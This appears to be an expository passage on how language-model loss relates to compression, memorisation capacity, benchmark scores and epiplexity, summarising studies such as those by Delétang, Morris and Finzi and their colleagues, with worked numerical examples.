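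A false rule may make a text harder to compress when the text also contains ways to check the rule. For example, someone who uses a wrong formula for the area of a field may later report that the fence or the seed ran out, and a predictor then needs extra bits to encode the mismatch. When Krestnikov added checks to the solutions, pair accuracy against the consistent false rule rose, but the experiment did not measure the correct solution's share.

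## Large language models: memorised text, shared structure and what a lower loss shows

When researchers know the rule that generated a text, they can compare it with what a network has learned. Nobody has such a rule for the web pages and books used to train large language models, but developers do know each model's loss. They have lowered the loss for years, and each reduction means that the model encodes text in fewer bits. A model can save those bits by inferring who is writing or by storing the text itself, and the loss does not distinguish between the two.

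### Compressing images and speech with a text model

Delétang and colleagues measured how well language models compress data that look nothing like their training text. The models encoded a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches, recorded speech and random bytes, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the model. Gzip and LZMA2 are general-purpose compressors, PNG is for images and FLAC is for sound.

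| Compressor | Images | Speech | Wikipedia | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 100.0 |
| FLAC | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 | 107.8 |
| gzip | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 100.0 |
| Transformer trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million parameters | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.0 | 224.0 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 53.4 | 23.1 | 8.9 | 103.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 48.0 | 21.0 | 8.3 | 100.8 |

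Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on web text, books and code, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The paper's abstract reports compressed sizes of 43.4 per cent of the original for images and 16.4 per cent for speech. Delétang and colleagues attribute these results to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to patterns in its input without changing its weights. Consistent with that explanation, compression improved as the models got further into each piece of data. But a pixel usually resembles its neighbours, and a sound sample is usually close to the one before. A model can save many bits by picking up these regularities without representing a face or a voice, so beating PNG is no evidence that it represents such things.

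The result for sound has not held up well on other recordings. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, point out that the earlier tests used only 8 bits per sample, while a CD uses 16. In their tests on speech, music, birdsong and sound effects, Llama 2 compressed less well than FLAC in 11 of 12 comparisons. Transformers trained on audio improved on FLAC's compression rate by an average of 217 per cent at 8 bits and 18 per cent at 16, but were 9 per cent worse at 24 bits, possibly because the lowest bits are mostly noise. For images, *Large Language Model for Lossless Image Compression with Visual Prompts* (2025) reports that a language model can beat both traditional and learned compressors if it also receives a visual summary of the picture.

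Counting the model's size reverses the ranking. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and one gigabyte of compressed Wikipedia text together take up about 140 times as much space as the original text. Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points more than LZMA2 on this text, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text to make up for its size. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia to 10.2 per cent of its original size, and the larger version would give a smaller total only after about 6.6 terabytes of text.

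The small transformer has the lowest total under this accounting, 17.7 per cent, although it more than doubles the size of an image. Its training text was the first tenth of the test file, which gave it an advantage. The shortest total description of a single gigabyte therefore comes from a model that is useless for anything else. Counting the weights at their full size may also overstate the total, because weights can contain much less information than the space they occupy.

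### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether models that compress text better also score better on benchmarks. They compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character, not bits per token, because models split text into tokens differently. They compressed recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context.

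The relation between average bits per character and average benchmark score was close to a straight line, with a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be perfect, and a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. It depended on choosing suitable text, and was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. For MMLU, a benchmark based largely on exams and textbooks, the correlation strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when they used textbooks instead of web pages.

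Three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than the line predicted from their compression. They also assigned unusually high probabilities to the benchmarks' questions, which suggests they may have trained on those questions. Huang and colleagues left these models out when fitting the line. DeepSeek's coding models also scored well above the line on two benchmarks. The researchers suspected this was because the models had trained on similar tasks, but could not confirm it.

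Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) later found a logarithmic relation instead of a linear one in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*. They compressed new code from GitHub and gave the models light extra training to compare them fairly. On a logarithmic curve, going from 0.4 to 0.2 bits per character brings the same gain in ability as going from 0.8 to 0.4, so a given saving matters more for models that already compress well. The two findings need not conflict, since a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight.

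Neither result shows that better compression causes better scores. Larger models with more and better training data tend to improve at both, so the correlation could be strong even if compression had no effect of its own. The comparison also includes only well-trained models, and a line through 31 average scores does not show how any of those scores was achieved. A model could get the same mark on a chemistry question by working out the answer or by recalling a similar question.

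Two other studies examined how models compress information internally. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, found that texts with shorter codes also occupy fewer dimensions in a model's activations, and that a model adapts faster to a collection of texts it already compresses well. *Learning is Forgetting; LLM Training As Lossy Compression* measures how efficiently a model's representations keep the information needed for prediction and discard the rest. This efficiency predicted scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, even across model families. It measures representations more directly than the loss does, but the evidence is still a correlation across models.

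### What one fact about an author is worth

Suppose a model encodes a 1,000-token document in 3,000 bits, and correctly inferring that the author is a nurse shortens the code by 2.5 bits. Raising the probability of a single word, such as *ward*, from 5 to 28 per cent would have the same effect, with every other prediction unchanged. The code length falls to 2,997.5 bits, a change of 0.08 per cent. If the document has 4,500 characters, the score falls from 0.6667 to 0.6661 bits per character.

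Comparing benchmark scores could not reveal such a difference. Another model could save the same 2.5 bits by memorising part of the copyright notice at the bottom of the page, and the two models would have identical scores. Even inferring 20 independent facts that each saved 2.5 bits would improve a model's score by less than 2 per cent.

A model can learn to infer a hidden cause even when doing so lowers its loss only slightly. In experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, small transformers learned to use the truth of one statement to predict another, though this saved only about 0.08 bits per example. Training depends on the total saving over many documents, and 2.5 bits per document adds up to 2.5 billion bits over a billion documents. So a trained model's loss gives little indication of whether it infers an author's profession, even though it may well have learned to do so by minimising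 that loss.

### Equal loss, different abilities

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) showed that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in how well they learn later tasks. Models that continued training after their loss had stopped falling tended to do better on these tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and ordinary training produced better models than an adversarial procedure that reached the same loss. The differences were clearest when the loss was close to its minimum. The paper concludes that the training procedure makes some solutions more likely than others that predict equally well.

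More recent work has found cases where the model with the higher loss does better. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of OLMo-2, an open model with a billion parameters, that differed only in *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. The usual setting gave a loss of 2.609, and two stronger settings gave 2.621 and 2.706. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the two higher-loss models did noticeably better. The highest loss would add about 112 bits to the 3,000-bit document, 45 times as many as the fact about the nurse.

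The models with higher losses had not necessarily learned more about the causes of text. Strong weight decay may simply make a network easier to retrain, as the paper's title implies. The loss is still a reasonable guide in general. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared a baseline with seven models trained on altered versions of the text. All seven had better average scores across five benchmarks than the baseline, but the models' ranking by loss did not fully match their ranking by accuracy. The paper still treats the loss as the better measure for comparing methods at this scale, because individual benchmark scores are too noisy.

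### Measuring memorisation

If a model can quote a passage from its training data, it may have stored the passage, or the passage may just be easy to predict. A model that completes "2 to the power of 100 is" correctly might have done the arithmetic. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of how text works:

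memorisation of a passage = bits under the reference model − bits under whichever of the two models encodes it better

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 120, the trained model has memorised 80 bits of it. If the trained model needs 230 bits, it has memorised none. This count includes some of the trained model's general knowledge if the reference is weak, and it misses the memorisation if the reference has also stored the passage.

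Random text avoids this problem because it contains nothing general to learn and its true probabilities are known. Morris and colleagues generated strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits. They trained transformers with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on collections of different sizes. Each model stored small collections completely, but once the collections passed a certain size, the total number of bits it stored stopped rising.

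This limit, which they call the model's *capacity*, was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or 36,000 strings. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised average capacity from only 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. The measured capacity is a lower bound, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

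Measured capacity also depends on the task. Morris and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of around 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with random labels and found about 0.8. The figure of 3.6 is therefore not a universal constant, although capacity does rise roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in these studies.

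### When the data exceed the capacity

With real text, a model can save bits both by memorising and by learning general patterns. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text after carefully removing duplicates. With small training sets, the models memorised nearly everything and predicted new text poorly. Their predictions got worse as the size of the training set approached a model's capacity, then improved quickly once it exceeded that capacity, while memorisation of individual passages declined.

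Morris and colleagues discuss the explanation that a model which can't store every passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this shared information also helps with new text. They describe models as memorising "until their capacity fills", but they compared models trained on different amounts of data, which does not show that a single large model first fills its capacity with quotations and then starts to learn grammar.

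They also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether they completed it exactly. With very small training sets, the models always did. With large ones, the success rate fell but levelled off above zero, at almost the same rate as for passages the models had never seen. In this setting, then, the remaining exact completions were evidence that the text was predictable, not that the models had stored it.

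Researchers usually test whether a passage was in the training data by checking whether the model gives it an unusually low loss. Morris and colleagues predict that this test will do no better than chance on average for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as most current models are. Their prediction is about the average passage in a collection without duplicates, so a model could still have memorised a passage that appears thousands of times on the web.

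### Why models both memorise and generalise

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. If each document has 1,000 tokens and takes 3,000 bits to store, the model could hold about 9.6 million documents word for word, even if it did nothing but memorise. Its training data amount to 15 billion such documents, so it could store fewer than one in a thousand.

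Whatever a model stores takes up capacity it could have used for something else. The next table compares the bits saved over the whole training set with the bits of capacity used. The sizes of the two inference methods are invented for illustration.

| What the model stores | Capacity used (bits) | Total saving (bits) | Saving per bit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document that appears once | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 |
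| A licence text that appears 10,000 times | 3,000 | 30 million | 10,000 |
| A way to infer the author's profession, worth 2.5 bits in every document | 1 million | 37.5 billion | 37,500 |
| A way to infer something worth 2.5 bits in one document in a million | 1 million | 37,500 | 0.04 |

A model that made the best use of its capacity would infer professions and memorise the licence. It would not store most documents that appear once or learn the rare inference. Two kinds of hidden cause can therefore be equally real and equally evident in the text where they occur, but only the common one is worth representing.

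Limited capacity thus has some of the same effect as minimum description length, because a model with no spare capacity can learn something new only by giving up something else. The analogy is idealised, because gradient descent does not compare the things a model could learn or choose the best combination. The model may memorise an easy phrase long before it learns a more valuable inference that requires several parts of the network to work together.

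### The model's share of the code

Capacity is the most information a model can hold. To estimate how much a particular model has learned, researchers often start with the length of the prequential code, which encodes each batch of data before the model trains on it. They subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the final model, as Yang and colleagues did with image classifiers, and count the remainder as bits that describe the model itself. On a graph of the loss during training, this remainder is the area between the curve and the final loss.

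Suppose an untrained model needs 10,000 bits to encode a batch, and it trains on ten batches from one of three sources. If the data are random, the number of bits per batch stays at 10,000. If they are a short repeating pattern, it falls to 100 after one batch. If they come from a richer source, it falls more slowly: 9,000, 8,200, 7,600, 7,100, 6,700, 6,400, 6,200, 6,100 and then 6,000.

| Source | Prequential code | Same data under the final model | Difference |
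|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Repeating pattern | 10,900 | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Richer source | 73,300 | 60,000 | 13,300 |

The final losses alone would rank the richer source between the repeating pattern and the random data. The difference ranks the richer source first, because the model kept learning from it the longest. The repeating pattern's 9,900 bits come entirely from the first batch, and smaller batches would reduce them.

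The subtraction is only a rough estimate. Both code lengths may be longer than necessary, so their difference need not be the length of any real description of the model. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid the subtraction by describing a model without describing its training data. They use two models, a student and a teacher. The teacher usually trains on real text, and the student learns from the teacher as follows:

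1. The sender and receiver hold identical copies of the student and use the same random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of candidate batches from the student's own probabilities.
2. The sender, who also has the teacher, chooses one candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities.
3. The sender transmits the candidate's number, and both sides train the student on that batch.

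If the student's and teacher's probabilities already match, almost any candidate works and the message is very short. The more their probabilities differ, the longer the message gets. The receiver never needs the teacher or the real text, so the message doesn't have to encode the unpredictable details of particular documents. Sending a large model this way could be extremely slow, but Qiu and colleagues can calculate the code length without sending it.

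Qiu and colleagues' code used about 1 bit per parameter for models whose size and training data make the best use of a given amount of computing, whereas Delétang and colleagues counted 16. At 1 bit each, 7 billion parameters would take 0.9 gigabytes instead of 14. Qiu and colleagues also found that among models with the same loss, larger ones have much shorter descriptions. A 2022 study similarly found that larger models with the same loss do better on later tasks. The shorter descriptions might explain the better performance, but neither study establishes that.

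### Separating structure from apparent randomness

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn the distinction between what a model learns and what it can't predict into a property of the data. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the code length of the data under that program, as in minimum description length. For the program that minimises their sum, the first term is the data's *epiplexity* and the second is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable to that learner.

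The time limit makes a large difference. A short program can produce the output of a cryptographic generator, but Finzi and colleagues prove that this output has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Nobody can search all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. For a given compute budget, they look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total code. The simpler estimate of the program's length is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. The student-teacher code gives a more rigorous estimate. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but the two mostly rank sources in the same order.

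One experiment used *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells that change step by step. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. That makes eight possible situations, so eight bits are enough to write down any rule. Finzi and colleagues gave language models a random row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. They compared three rules, known by their standard numbers:

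- Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern. The loss fell quickly to its minimum, and the data had little epiplexity and little entropy.
- Rule 30 produces chaotic behaviour. The loss did not fall at all, so the data had high entropy and almost no epiplexity.
- Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide. The loss kept falling slowly with more computing, and the data had high epiplexity and moderate entropy.

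All three programs are equally short, so the length of the true program does not determine how much a network will learn from its output.

Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small photographs. The photographs contained the most total information but the least epiplexity, because more than 99 per cent of their information was unpredictable detail. Web text had the most epiplexity, although it was still a tiny fraction of the text's total information. This may help explain why text is so useful for pretraining, but epiplexity measures only the amount of structure and does not identify it as grammar, knowledge of authors or something with no simple name.

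### Structure that an encoding hides

How well a model learns also depends on how the same information is encoded. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) describes an attempt to train language models on text that another model had already compressed. Compression shortens text, so a model could process more text with the same compute. A small transformer first compressed web text by arithmetic coding, to an average of about 1.5 bits per byte. The researchers then cut the resulting bits into tokens and trained models of up to 2 billion parameters to predict them, but the models did no better than chance.

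Models would inevitably fail to learn from very well compressed text, since perfectly compressed text looks random. But they also failed when the researchers replaced the small transformer with a table of byte frequencies. That table needs 4.6 bits per byte, so more than two thirds of its output was still redundant. The compressed text preserved all the spelling, grammar and meaning, and a program could recover the original exactly.

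Arithmetic code is hard for a model to read because the model has to track an interval that shrinks with every character, using very precise numbers. The same eight bits can also stand for quite different text depending on everything before them. When the researchers trained models just to compress or decompress text, the models learned to do so only for the first few tokens.

The remedy was to restart the code at regular intervals. With a restart every 16 bits, each token stood for a short piece of text that a model could interpret on its own, and the models learned. The best of them predicted text better than models trained on bytes with the same amount of computation per byte, but not as well as models of the same size trained on ordinary tokens. With longer intervals, models learned mainly the tokens near the start of each interval. Every version of the text had the same hidden causes,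 and only the encoding determined whether a transformer could learn anything about them.

### Structure missing from the generating program

A limited learner may also learn things that are not in the program behind the data, partly because that program takes too long to run. A network could predict a cellular automaton exactly by applying the rule 48 times in a row, but a network with too few steps of computation needs shortcuts. In the Game of Life, an automaton on a two-dimensional grid, small shapes called gliders travel across the grid. An observer can predict where a glider will be much later without calculating every step in between. The glider is not part of the rule, and a list of shapes, speeds and collisions is longer than the rule, but the list is quicker to use.

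Finzi and colleagues looked for this trade-off with rule 54. One network had to predict the final row directly, while another could write out the rows in between. With a small computing budget, the direct network gave the shorter total code, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. It had probably found the short rule. The code lengths fit this explanation well, but they do not show which patterns the direct network was using before the drop.

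The other reason is that prediction can require inference that generation does not. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's 2019 example of a detective novel that is about to name the murderer. To predict the name, a reader has to work it out from the clues, whereas the novelist could have chosen the murderer first and invented clues to fit.

They tested a simple version with sequences of eight symbols. A table gives the probability of each symbol following each other symbol, and a new random table generates each sequence. The network received part of the table and had to predict the sequence. It could look up the probabilities in the rows it had, but had to estimate those in the missing rows from the symbols that had appeared so far. The generating program has the whole table, so it never estimates. The network's final loss still matched the best possible result from using both lookup and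 estimation. The data had more epiplexity when the network needed both methods than when either was enough.

So a network can contain useful structure that corresponds to no part of the process that produced its data. For ordinary text, this makes a model's internal features harder to interpret. A feature that improves prediction might represent something the writer had in mind, part of a method for inferring it, or a shortcut used because simulating the full process would take too much computation.

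The order of the data can also change what a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would need the same number of bits for both orders, but working out the moves from the final position is much harder than working out the position from the moves. Networks trained on the harder order had a higher loss, and the data in that order had higher epiplexity.

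The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on two new tasks. Both sets of networks did about equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder order were considerably more accurate at judging which side had the advantage. These networks had compressed their training data less well but had learned more that was useful for judging positions.
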